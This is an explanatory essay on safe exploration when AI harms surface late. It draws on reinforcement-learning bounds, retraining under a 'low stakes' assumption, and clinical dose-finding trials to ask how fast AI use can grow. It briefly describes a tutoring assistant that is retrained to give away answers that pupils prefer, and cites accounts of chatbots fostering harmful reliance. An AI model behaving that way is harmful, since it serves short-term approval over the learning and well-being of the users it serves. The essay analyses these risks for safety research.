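# Safe exploration when AI harms appear only after long delays

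## What is safe exploration, and what kinds of delay can hide a harm?

Safe exploration means learning by trying new actions, or releasing new systems, while keeping the resulting harm below a set limit. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. Much of the early work concerned robots and aircraft, where a failure, such as a helicopter crash, is immediately visible. AI systems in everyday use can cause harm over a wider range of timescales. *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy of harms from large language models, covers harms ranging from false medical advice, which can hurt someone seconds after a query, to wage polarisation, which builds up over years. Most methods for safe exploration limit harm by monitoring for it, so they depend on harm appearing quickly.

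Suppose a company releases a new version of a tutoring assistant in September. In the first month, pupils rate it above the old version, hand in more homework and get more of it right, and complaints do not rise. The company moves every school to the new version. A year later, the schools set a mathematics test without the assistant, and the pupils who used it most do clearly worse than similar pupils did the year before. The early measures were accurate but did not show the loss, because pupils did all the measured work with the assistant open.

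The case is invented, but the weakness in its early measures is familiar. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that benchmarks and one-shot preference tests show much about people's immediate reactions to an answer but little about its later effects, such as over-reliance and feeling less competent.

### Exploration, baseline policies and regret

A learner explores when it takes an action that does not look best given what it knows, in order to learn from the result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes safe exploration in a short list of practical research problems and calls it arguably the most studied of them. The paper warns that common methods explore blindly. Epsilon-greedy sometimes picks an action at random, and R-max treats anything it has not yet tried as promising. In an Atari game the worst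 outcome is a lost life or a lower score, but a robot can destroy itself or enter a state it cannot leave.

Engineers can often hard-code rules against dangerous actions, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this works only when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all. For harder settings, they collected more general remedies: exploring in simulation, staying where even the worst action is recoverable, checking risky actions with a person, or limiting how far the learner strays from a baseline policy.

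A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A baseline policy is one that people already trust, such as the old version of the tutoring assistant or a controller trained on an expert pilot's flights. The learner can start from it and fall back on it.

Regret is the running total of how much more a learner has lost than some chosen policy would have lost over the same period. It depends heavily on which policy is chosen, so the new assistant might have no regret compared with the old one but plenty compared with the best safe tutor anyone could build. Regret also measures only performance, so safe learning needs a separate limit on harm because a learner can have low regret and still hurt people.

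### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write that limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it in its usual form. At each step t the learner finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s,a) and a cost c(s,a). It then looks for the policy π that solves:

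maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

E is the average over all random outcomes, γ is a discount factor slightly below one that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on harm. The goal is to get as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below d. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, J_c is roughly the probability of failure.

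A limit on expected cost, meaning average harm, can hide rare but severe harms. A release that causes 0.1 units of harm to each of 1,000 users has the same expected cost as one that causes 100 units to a single user and none to the rest. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises the expected-cost limit for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as a weakness of methods that learn the task and the safety constraint together. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven ways to write the constraint, some of them stricter. They differ in whether the limit applies to a total or to every step, and whether it must hold on average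 or with certainty.

For late harm, the similarities among the seven matter more than their differences. Each starts from either a cost that depends on the current state and action or a list of unsafe states, and the learning algorithms built on them assume that this information arrives as the learner acts. In *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm observes the state, picks an action and incurs the cost, all within one step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) allows the cost signal to be noisy, but the signal still arrives as soon as the learner reaches a state.

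The DOPE algorithm depends on observing the cost of each action when it is tried. For every pairing of state and action, it keeps an estimate of the cost and adds a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows, so an action counts as dangerous until it has a record. The learner starts with no data on which policies are safe, so Bura and colleagues also assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is given to the learner and is below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit determines how much room the learner has to explore, and the bound on regret gets worse as the gap narrows. If the harm took a year to appear, the learner could log a thousand tries in the first month, each with a recorded cost of zero.

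The formula also allows the cost to be assigned instead to the later step when the harm appears. But the run would then have to last until that step, and discounting would reduce the harm's weight. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a harm that appears after 365 days counts for less than 3% of the same harm today.

Recent definitions of the field build on the same constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. Wachi and colleagues link "safe exploration" to the strict case, in which the cost stays under its threshold at every step, even while the system is still learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar requirement to systems that learn from people's judgements. Its theorem covers,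 with a stated probability, every policy the algorithm runs while learning, not just the final one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration most loosely, as minimising undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. This definition also best fits a product release. The paper's example is self-driving cars, whose makers advertise that they use data from cars already on the road to improve their software. These companies are therefore exploring in an environment that includes other road users.

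### Four delays between a cause and its discovery

*LLM Harms* sorts AI harms by when they appear, and *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) similarly lists "manifestation latency" among the properties that shape how harms unfold. A single term for the delay is too coarse because several different things can take up the time between a release and the discovery that it did harm. The tutoring case has four of them.

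| Delay | In the tutoring case | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction period: from exposure to the start of damage | September to January, as pupils stop practising and fall behind | Light or irregular use |
| Latent period: from damage to the point where someone could observe it | January to the next September, when the first unaided test takes place | Rare or insensitive tests |
| Reporting delay: from observable harm to an entry in the records | September to December, when the schools send in their results | People who do not notice the harm |
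| Attribution: from report to an identified cause | December to spring or later, since the company has replaced the model twice and the schools have a new textbook | Everything else that has changed since |

The terms "induction period" and "latent period" come from epidemiology. In a textbook chapter from San José State University, the induction period ends when disease becomes inevitable, and the latent period runs from then until clinical signs appear. In practice, nobody observes the moment when one ends and the other begins. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods* was written to judge how long after a Vietnam veteran's last exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange a respiratory cancer could still be presumed to result from it. It describes the distinction but counts all the time from first exposure to detectable disease as one period. *In search of induction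 and latency periods* (Jacquez, Meliker and Kaufmann, 2007) models the two separately, but treats both as unobservable and tries a range of values. In 374 cases of bladder cancer in Michigan, the clustering stood out for an induction period of about 5 years and a latent period of about 19.5 years, though the paper warns that uneven sampling may explain the clusters.

With AI systems, the start of damage is at least as hard to see. From here on, "latency" therefore means the induction and latent periods combined, or the time from an exposure until its harm can be observed.

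Latency varies from person to person. In the National Academies' simplest example, people eat contaminated mayonnaise at a church picnic and fall ill at different times, so epidemiologists usually give a range. Slow measurement can also make a harm seem slower than it is. Access to care and the quality of screening both affect when a cancer is found, and a short unaided test every month would have cut the tutoring delay from a year to a few months.

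People may not report a harm because they don't know it is affecting them. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), on emotional harms from language models, argues that whether a person can perceive a harm depends partly on its timescale. A pupil who uses AI for homework, for example, has no apparent reason to complain while the marks stay good.

Attribution can be hard even when the harm is immediate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* describes how, after two crashes involving automated driving, the US National Transportation Safety Board had to look past the immediate technical failures and found that the probable cause was a lack of adequate safety measures around the system. Delay makes attribution harder. Jacquez and colleagues note that the average American moves house every five to seven years, so few cancer patients still live where they were exposed. Users change model versions far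 more often than they move, usually without choosing to, and a record that gives only the product's name doesn't identify which version they used.

Engineers also use "delay" for something much shorter. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys controllers that act on old sensor readings or whose commands take effect late. A common remedy is to give the controller its last few observations and actions along with the current observation, which works well when the delay is short and fixed. Other theoretical work studies learners whose feedback arrives late, and *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves that safety then unavoidably increases regret.

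### Harms that can be undone, and how much exposure they need

Late discovery matters less when the damage can still be repaired. The pupils in the tutoring case can probably catch up with some months of practice. Other harms can no longer be undone by the time anyone sees them. Diethylstilbestrol, a drug once given to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later.

Researchers on safe exploration have long cared about reversibility. Amodei and colleagues mention a definition of safety as staying in states where actions can be reversed, and Wachi and colleagues cite a 2012 algorithm that must keep a way back to its safe starting state. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from unsafe states to find states that seem safe but where every available action might lead to an unsafe one. Reaching such a state is quite similar to reaching the end of what epidemiologists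 call the induction period, after which the disease will come whatever the patient does. However, the algorithm can only work backwards from harms it has already recorded, and a harm with a year's latency will be missing from that record for at least a year.

Harms also differ in how much exposure they require. In the model of cancer that the National Academies describe, a single exposure to a chemical may start the disease, while promoting its growth may take many exposures, and the early growths are often reversible. If an AI harm needs repeated exposure, returning to the baseline policy can protect current users as well as future ones, since many current users will not yet have had enough exposure to be hurt, but if one exposure is enough, returning protects only people the new model has not reached.

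People can plausibly reverse over-reliance on a tutor, but other harms of repeated use may have permanent effects. The 2026 position paper on well-being relays accounts in which families of chatbot users describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, ending in some cases in involuntary hospitalisation or jail. These accounts can show how an episode unfolded, but not how common such episodes are or how much of the harm the chatbot caused. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that a series of exchanges can harm the user even if each one is acceptable. The argument rests mainly on research on social media, so for conversational AI it is more a well-motivated hypothesis than a finding.

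Repeated use also makes it harder to decide when the delay begins. Epidemiologists usually count a smoker's latency from the first cigarette. But someone who has used five versions of an AI assistant may have first used the harmful version years after they started using the product.

Harm from a single exposure can take just as long to appear. An automated fraud check might wrongly flag a customer once, and the customer might learn of it only a year later, when a bank refuses a loan. Correcting the file ends the problem if the flag has had no other effects.

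Memorised personal data is the harder case because it is less clear when the harm begins. A language model can memorise someone's private details during a single training run and reproduce them much later, when a user prompts it in the right way. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the risk before that point as real but unrealised, and developers can still reduce it, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data or trying to make the model unlearn the details. Once a stranger has read the details, the disclosure cannot be undone. *Beyond Disclosure* also argues that harm may begin before disclosure, if a company keeps the data or uses it for consequential decisions outside the context in which the person gave it. On that view, the latency is shorter than the date of the leak suggests, and the harm may have been observable from the day the company trained the model.

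## Why do safe-learning guarantees weaken when harm is seen late?

A safe learner starts from the baseline policy and moves away from it only when results show that another policy does better. Its guarantee depends on that comparison, but a harm that has not yet appeared makes the new policy look better than it is.

Suppose the new tutoring assistant, compared with the old version, lowers each pupil's loss by one unit in the first month, through better homework, but raises it by five units a year later. For the first year, the new version looks better by one unit per pupil in every comparison, although it is four units worse overall. Enrolling more pupils doesn't help, because a larger sample only narrows the error bars around the wrong figure.

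### How a learner leaves the baseline

*Prudent-Banker* analyzes this decision for a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list and sees only that action's loss. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and the loss from round t arrives d_t rounds later. The losses can follow any sequence, including one that an adversary chose in advance to defeat the learner.

In each round the algorithm draws its action from a mixture:

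x_t = (1 − α) x^c + α x̂_t

Here x^c is the baseline's set of probabilities over the actions, x̂_t is the exploring learner's, and α is the share given to exploration. Let R be an upper bound on the exploring learner's regret against any fixed policy. The algorithm starts with α = 1/R. If the baseline was the best policy, the first phase adds at most α × R = 1 unit of loss, the same as one round with the worst possible outcome.

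The learner needs evidence that the baseline is poor before it explores more. It keeps a running estimate of how much more the baseline would have lost than the best alternative in hindsight. When feedback is not delayed, it doubles α and restarts once this gap exceeds 2R. The exploring learner trails the best alternative by at most R, so by then it has beaten the baseline by at least R. The mixture receives a share α of that gain, which is at least 1 unit in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The fourth phase can lose at most 8, and the learner has already gained at least 7, so its overall loss against the baseline is never more than 1.

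### Hidden debt

When results are delayed, the learner can compute the gap only from losses that have already arrived. The missing losses may show that the alternative did much worse than it seemed, in which case the learner would have doubled its exploration because of a gain it never made. *Prudent-Banker* calls these unseen losses a "hidden debt" and accounts for them by raising the threshold from 2R to 2R + ξ, where the slack ξ covers the worst case for the missing results.

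The size of ξ follows from two limits. The first is on how many results can be missing at once. The most recent missing result has a delay of at least one round, the one before it at least two, and so on, so m missing results require a total delay of at least m(m+1)/2. If D is the sum of all delays, m can't be much more than √(2D). The second limit is on how far one missing result can shift the estimate. Since the learner sees only the action it took, it divides each loss by the probability of that action, which makes the estimates for rare actions large. If the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ, one missing result can shift the gap by at most 2/δ. Multiplying the two limits gives:

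ξ = (√(8D + 1) − 1) / δ

The learner isn't given D in advance. It starts with a low estimate, and whenever the delays add up to more than the estimate, it at least doubles the estimate and restarts from its most cautious mixture.

This works because the algorithm tracks which past rounds have results and which are still waiting for them. Overseers of an AI release usually have no such record. A user whom the system will harm next year looks the same today as one it will never harm. If the company records a month without complaints as a month without harm, the calculation treats each of those users as an arrived result with zero loss, and the slack doesn't cover them.

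### What the guarantee costs

*Prudent-Banker* proves a bound on regret against the best single action in hindsight. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/√δ, the bound grows as √T + √D, where T is the number of rounds and D is the total delay summed over all rounds. With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. If every result arrives 100 rounds late, D is 1,000,000 and √D is 1,000. The delay raises the sum from about 100 to about 1,100, or from 1% to 11% of the largest loss possible over the run.

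These figures describe only how the bound grows, and the algorithm's constants make the example look much worse. In the easiest case, with two actions that the baseline takes equally often, the threshold for a total delay of 1,000,000 is about 93,000. The gap can grow by at most 2 per round, so it can't exceed 20,000 over 10,000 rounds. The thresholds for smaller guesses of D are lower, but those stages end too soon for the gap to reach them. The learner would therefore stay almost entirely on the baseline, which is safe, but it would learn almost nothing it could act on. A tighter proof might lower the constants, and a much longer run would eventually let the learner move away from the baseline.

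The other guarantee limits regret against the baseline. The bound is O(1) in the abstract, a constant however long the run lasts, but O(log D) in the theorem. The difference comes from the restarts, because the learner can lose about 1 unit relative to the baseline in each stage, and the number of stages grows with the logarithm of D. In the example there are at most 21 stages, so the learner loses at most about 21 units over 10,000 rounds. The two bounds are equivalent in the paper's notation, which ignores logarithmic factors.

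The paper also argues that no algorithm this safe can do much better. The proof compares two environments that differ only in whether one action is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. A learner that frequently tries this action breaks the safety limit where the action is worse, and a learner that avoids it misses the gain where it is better. With delay, the results of each block of rounds stay hidden until the block ends, so the learner is slow to find out which environment it is in.

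From this, *Prudent-Banker* states a minimum regret of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), which matches what the algorithm achieves. The formal proof supports a weaker bound when delays are long. It produces the √D term when every delay is one round, but then D is about equal to T. For equal delays of 100 rounds, its formula gives only √(T/δ), the same as with no delay. An older result cited in the paper shows that delay causes regret of at least about √D even when the learner has no safety requirement. The √D term is therefore well established, but the claim that safety multiplies it by 1/√δ under long delays is not yet proved.

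The experiments also don't show what happens with long delays. They ran for 50,000 rounds with 100 actions and delayed only about 3% of the results, mostly by a few rounds. The average delay across all results was never more than 0.08 rounds. Even these short delays changed the learner's behaviour. With immediate feedback, the share of exploration rose to 1 and stayed there, but with delays it repeatedly fell back as the learner restarted. With one-round delays, the learner's cumulative loss was somewhat higher than the baseline's for most of the run.

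### What "safe" means in the proof

The slack covers the missing results only because no single loss can exceed 1. If a loss of 1 stands for a wrong answer, a death would exceed the maximum loss. If it stands for a death, the guarantee in the example above allows about 21 more deaths than the baseline, and the everyday differences between two tutoring assistants become so small that the learner would need a very long run to detect them.

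The guarantee also holds only in expectation, and only for a total that combines performance and harm into one number. The learner can therefore offset a serious harm to one person with small benefits to thousands, and losses in later phases with gains from earlier ones. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that limits on expected cost also leave the learner with too little feedback to learn from as violations become rare. Delay makes this worse, because the few violations the learner does see may come from a policy it abandoned long ago.

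The most troubling assumption is that the baseline itself takes every action with probability at least δ. The assumption is there because, as *Prudent-Banker* recounts, Lattimore proved in 2015 that a learner with constant regret against one fixed action must have regret that grows in proportion to T against some other action. To keep its regret constant, the learner has to choose the fixed action almost every time, so it never finds out that another has become better. A baseline that explores a little avoids this problem.

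With 100 actions and δ = 0.001, as in the experiments, such a baseline takes even its rarest action about ten times in 10,000 rounds. This is harmless if the actions are advertisements. But if the rarest action is catastrophic, a learner that copies the baseline exactly will cause about ten catastrophes and have zero regret, because the baseline causes them too. The designers could remove the action only if they already knew it was dangerous, and they may not know that when the harm appears late.

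*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that the guarantees in most of learning theory suit only mistakes that people can repair. These guarantees count √T regret as success because the average loss per round shrinks, although the total keeps growing. For a catastrophe, which the paper defines as any irreparable harm, the total has to approach zero. The paper's learner therefore maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and it can ask a mentor what to do.

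Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But the learner can come close to the mentor's record while asking less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary methods, and if an action that the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to settings where actions have lasting effects on the environment.

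Delayed harm doesn't affect this algorithm, because it learns from the mentor's choices and not from observed harm. That makes it attractive when the first case of a harm would be irreversible. But Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. A doctor supervising a medical AI can pass on what doctors have learned from decades of late side effects. No one has had decades to observe how daily chatbot use affects people, so a mentor may know as little about those effects as the learner does.

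### Feedback that arrives too late to count

Another way to handle delay is to set a deadline. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (Guo, Zhu and Liu, 2022) studies a learner that chooses a setting x, such as a dose, to maximise an unknown reward f(x) while keeping an unknown constraint function g(x) at or below zero. Its method, RPOL, adds up violations without letting safe rounds cancel them, so a policy that alternates between one unit over the limit and one unit under it counts as unsafe in half of all rounds.

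In the version for delayed feedback, the learner uses a result only if it arrives within m rounds. Until then, and forever after if it misses the deadline, the learner enters zero:

recorded cost = actual cost, if the delay is at most m and the result has arrived; otherwise 0

The limit is g(x) ≤ 0, so a recorded zero means the action stayed within it. A harm that appears after m + 1 rounds is therefore permanently recorded as no violation.

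Guo and colleagues can still prove a bound because counting late results as zero shrinks all the estimates by the same factor on average. Let ρ be the probability that a result arrives within m rounds. The learner estimates ρ × g(x) instead of the true cost g(x). As long as ρ is above zero, this estimate is positive wherever g(x) is, so with enough data the learner can still find the unsafe settings. The bound on total violations grows roughly as (√T + m)/ρ, so it is about twice as large when half the results arrive in time as when all of them do, and about 100 times as large when only 1% do. If harm always takes longer than m rounds to appear, ρ is zero and there is no bound.

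The proof also assumes that delays follow the same distribution for every action. Late harms are likely to break this assumption. Suppose that 95% of an AI system's results arrive within the window, but the harm from one feature always takes longer. Overall, ρ is 0.95 and the bound looks reassuring. But the recorded harm for that feature is always zero, so the learner will keep using it as long as its reward is high.

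A longer window would catch more, but the bound grows with the window length, m. With 10,000 daily rounds and a one-year window, m is 365 while √T is 100, so the window would account for most of the bound. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, delays averaged 15 rounds and almost never exceeded 30. Their method did better than three others that did not adjust for delay, but the experiment did not test long delays.

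RPOL is also less cautious than its "pessimistic" estimate of cost suggests. The estimate is the low end of the plausible range, so the learner doesn't penalise a setting until there is fairly clear evidence of a violation. The DOPE algorithm instead treats an action as dangerous until the action has a track record. This difference matters a great deal when harm comes late, because the learner goes a long time without evidence.

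### Can retraining correct late errors?

AI companies usually release a model, collect data on its behaviour and retrain it, rather than using bandit algorithms to decide on releases. The argument that this is safe depends on what alignment researchers call the "low stakes" assumption, that no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the model before the errors add up to serious harm.

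In a formal version, ρ now stands for the largest loss any single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers have trained it on the result of an earlier one. Under idealised conditions, the total shortfall after T decisions, compared with a model that does what its developers intend, is at most of order ρk√T. The assumption holds if ρk, the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

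If the result of a decision is visible at once, k depends only on how often the developers retrain. Suppose they retrain monthly and the system is used at a constant rate. If a harm takes 24 months to appear, its first correction comes after about 25 months instead of one, which makes both k and the bound 25 times as large. Retraining weekly would hardly help, because nearly all of the wait is for the harm to appear.

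Under the bound, the average shortfall per decision still falls over time, as ρk/√T. Reaching the level that would hold without the latency would take 25² = 625 times as many decisions, or 25 times as many under a bound of the √D kind. In either case, the guarantee is useful only if the same system, causing the same kind of harm, stays in use for far longer than the latency.

Retraining can make matters worse during those 24 months, because the developers retrain the model about 24 times on data that include its early benefits but none of its late harm. If pupils prefer a tutor that gives away the answer, each round of training can make the tutor more likely to do so. The overall stakes can also be high even when each decision has low stakes, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that no one understands at the time.

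The low-stakes argument allows for questions whose answers take years by weakening the goal. The system only has to do as well as an intended model would in expectation, given what can be known when it acts, rather than in actual results. This replaces feedback with prediction. Engineers do the same in control systems, where Alves Neto recommends predictive models for delays that are long but regular. Such a model can estimate where a robot is now from an old sensor reading because it has learned how the robot moves. But there are no earlier cases from which a model could learn how a late harm from a new AI system develops. Even for control systems, Alves Neto finds that most methods designed for delay lack formal guarantees of stability.

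### How growth leaves most outcomes pending

We have so far assumed a constant number of users. Growth makes the problem worse, because people exposed recently then make up a large share of everyone exposed.

Suppose the total number of people who have used a system doubles every six months, and a harm takes 24 months to appear. The total doubles four times in 24 months, so if 1,000,000 people have used the system by now, only 1/16 of them, or 62,500, first used it at least 24 months ago. The other 937,500 started too recently for the harm to have appeared, so its absence among them is not evidence that the system doesn't cause it.

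Suppose no one has reported any harm. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the risk could still be. If each person has the same probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. We can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 3/n.

Only 62,500 of the 1,000,000 people exposed have been observed for long enough, so the correct upper bound is 3/62,500, or 48 in a million. That means up to 48 harms among the people already exposed. If the company uses n = 1,000,000 instead, it gets an upper bound of 3 in a million, or 3 harms.

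The figure of 48 doesn't depend on the size of the user base. With steady doubling, the number of harms that a clean record still allows is:

3 × 2^(latency / doubling time)

A company with 100 million users has 100 times as many people with mature follow-up, but also 100 times as many pending outcomes. Latency and the speed of growth matter far more:

| Latency | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
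|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 24 months | 12 | 48 | 768 |
| 36 months | 24 | 192 | 12,288 |

If the company stopped adding users and still saw no harm 24 months later, the bound would fall to 3 in every case with that latency. Trials that search for a safe dose of a drug with late side effects have the same problem, and often pause enrolment while they wait.

The same ratio applies once harms begin to appear. If the number of people exposed doubles every six months and harm takes 24 months to appear, there will be about 16 harms among the people already exposed for each one visible so far. If a single exposure is enough to cause the harm, withdrawing the system on the day of the first report would still leave about 15 to come.

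A fixed latency of 24 months is a simplification. If half the harms took 12 months to appear and half took 36, the average would still be 24, but the faster ones would give an earlier warning. The clean record would then be consistent with about 23 harms instead of 48. This improvement depends on someone recognising that the fast and slow cases have the same cause.

The bound also gets worse when other assumptions fail. The rule of three assumes that any harm would have reached the records. If only one harm in ten does, the 62,500 people provide as much evidence as 6,250, and the record is consistent with as many as 480 harms. Early users may also differ from later ones. The first people to adopt an AI tutor may be confident pupils with attentive parents, and their good results would be weak evidence about the risk to a child who joins when the whole school does.

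The calculation also assumes that everyone used the same system. The 62,500 people with mature follow-up began with the model offered two years ago. If the company has replaced it every six months, no one has used the current version for longer than six months. For a harm specific to that version, n is zero and the rule of three gives no upper bound.

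## How fast may use of an AI system grow while outcomes are still pending?

Cancer researchers face this question in phase I trials, the first tests of a treatment in people, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors start with a low dose and give later patients more if earlier ones tolerate it. Chemotherapy usually causes its serious side effects within the first treatment cycle of about 28 days, so doctors can wait a month before deciding whether to raise the dose. With many newer drugs, side effects take longer to appear. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas, 2018) cites an analysis of 576 melanoma patients on the immunotherapy nivolumab, in which the median time to onset was 5 weeks for skin problems but 15 weeks for kidney problems.

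Researchers can choose too high a dose when they judge a drug by its first treatment cycles. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) describes a lung cancer trial that combined the drug erlotinib with a second drug. The trial's researchers recommended dose level 3 based on the first two cycles, but two of the six patients at level 2, a lower dose, later had to withdraw because of side effects.

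### Partial credit for partial follow-up

Waiting for every patient's outcome would make such trials very slow. The time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM) lets doctors treat the next patient at once. It weights each earlier patient by the share of follow-up completed so far. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps for using it.

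Before the trial, the team chooses an observation window T, a target risk of serious side effects, and a starting guess of the risk at each dose. A dose-toxicity curve with one adjustable number, a, ties the doses together:

risk at dose k = (starting guess for dose k)^a

If a = 1, the guesses were right. A value below 1 raises the estimated risk at every dose, and a value above 1 lowers it, so results at one dose also change the estimates for the others.

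Each patient then gets a weight w. For a patient followed for time t without a serious side effect, w = t/T. Once a patient has a serious side effect, w = 1, however early it came. The likelihood, which measures how well a given curve fits the results, is a product with one factor per patient:

- w × risk, for a patient with a serious side effect
- 1 − w × risk, for a patient without one so far

A patient who started yesterday has a weight near zero and a factor near 1, and so hardly affects the estimate.

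Suppose the window is 24 weeks, the target risk is 20%, and the starting guesses of the risk at three dose levels are 10%, 20% and 35%. Five patients have received level 2, where the unknown risk is p.

| Patient | Weeks followed | Serious side effect | Weight | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | No | 1 | 1 − p |
| 2 | 10 | Yes, in week 10 | 1 | p |
| 3 | 18 | Not so far | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75p |
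| 4 | 12 | Not so far | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5p |
| 5 | 6 | Not so far | 0.25 | 1 − 0.25p |

The product of the five factors is largest when p is about 31%, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.74. The curve then gives estimated risks of 18% for level 1 and 46% for level 3. The sixth patient therefore gets level 1, the dose closest to the target. The full method also combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for a. A typical prior changes the estimates by a few percentage points but doesn't change the choice of dose.

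If the team had counted the three pending patients as unharmed, it would have seen one side effect in five patients, or 20%, and kept the sixth patient on level 2. If it had used only the two complete records, it would have estimated the risk at 50%.

The weight t/T assumes that side effects are equally likely at any point in the window. If most of them came in the last month, patient 3's 18 weeks without side effects should count for far less than 0.75. In their trial of the drug olaparib, Van Werkhoven and colleagues expected about as many side effects in the first three months as in the following nine, so they gave half the weight to each period.

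### Simpler rules and pauses

The rolling six design doesn't need a dose-toxicity curve. It allows up to six patients on a dose level, and the next patient's dose depends on how many of them have had a serious side effect, how many have finished follow-up and how many are still pending. In one trial in children and young adults with a brain tumour, doctors could raise the dose if none of three to six patients, or at most one of six, had a serious side effect, and they had to lower it if two or more did. Van Werkhoven and colleagues cite a comparison in which TITE-CRM found the right dose more often than rolling six without exposing more patients to toxic doses.

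A trial can also pause enrolment while it waits for outcomes. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest checking whether a pause could help by working out the next dose twice, first assuming that every pending patient will have a serious side effect and then assuming that none will. If the dose is the same both times, waiting gains nothing. In the five-patient example, the best case is one side effect in five, which keeps level 2, and the worst is four in five, which rules it out, so a pause would be informative. For an AI release with most outcomes pending, the best and worst cases will nearly always lead to different decisions.

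These designs can save a lot of time. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 141 published trials that used them, nearly all in cancer. The windows in the TITE-CRM trials ranged from 3 to 104 weeks, with a median of 12. One trial in pancreatic cancer took about 75 weeks and would have taken 162 if each decision had waited for complete follow-up.

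The review also found that outsiders can rarely check the decisions made in TITE-CRM trials. Only 5 of the 61 trials reported enough to repeat the final analysis, and more than half did not report when the side effects occurred, so outsiders cannot test whether the weights were right. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the fifth patient received a higher dose before two earlier patients had completed the follow-up that the trial's own rule required, and the published paper gives no reason. All 76 rolling six trials reported enough to repeat the final analysis, because it requires only simple counts.

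### What carries over to an AI release

A dose is something that designers can raise in steps and expect to increase the risk to each person. An AI system's autonomy fits this description fairly well. An email assistant might first draft replies, then send them after the user approves, and then send them on its own. But the curve assumes that a higher dose is always riskier, and Wages and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail for immunotherapies. It could also fail for autonomy, if people check a nearly autonomous assistant so carelessly that it does more damage than a fully autonomous one with better safeguards.

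The number of users is a less natural dose because, for most harms, adding users puts more people at risk without changing the risk to each. But some harms do depend on scale. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and compete for a limited number of retraining places. Every scenario ends with the same amount of automation but reaches it at a different speed. When the main phase of adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% to 26%. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from observed AI adoption. If the mechanism is right, a small early release would not reveal this harm, because a queue for retraining forms only when many people lose their jobs at once.

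Three other assumptions are harder to carry over to AI. Clinicians choose the window T from experience with similar treatments, but AI developers have no comparable record. If the window is six months and the harm takes 24 months to appear, every user followed for six months counts as full evidence of safety.

The likelihood also multiplies one factor per patient, which is valid only if patients' outcomes are independent. But users of an AI system are exposed to the same flaws and influence one another. Suppose 10,000 pupils use a tutor in schools of 500 each, and the outcomes of pupils in the same school have a correlation of 0.05. After the usual correction for clustered data, the 10,000 pupils provide about as much evidence as 385 independent pupils.

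A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI model may be replaced before follow-up ends. If a new model replaces the old one every six months and the follow-up window is 24 months, no user of any one version reaches a weight above 0.25. Follow-up can carry over from one version to the next only for harms that the versions share, and possibly nobody knows which harms those are.

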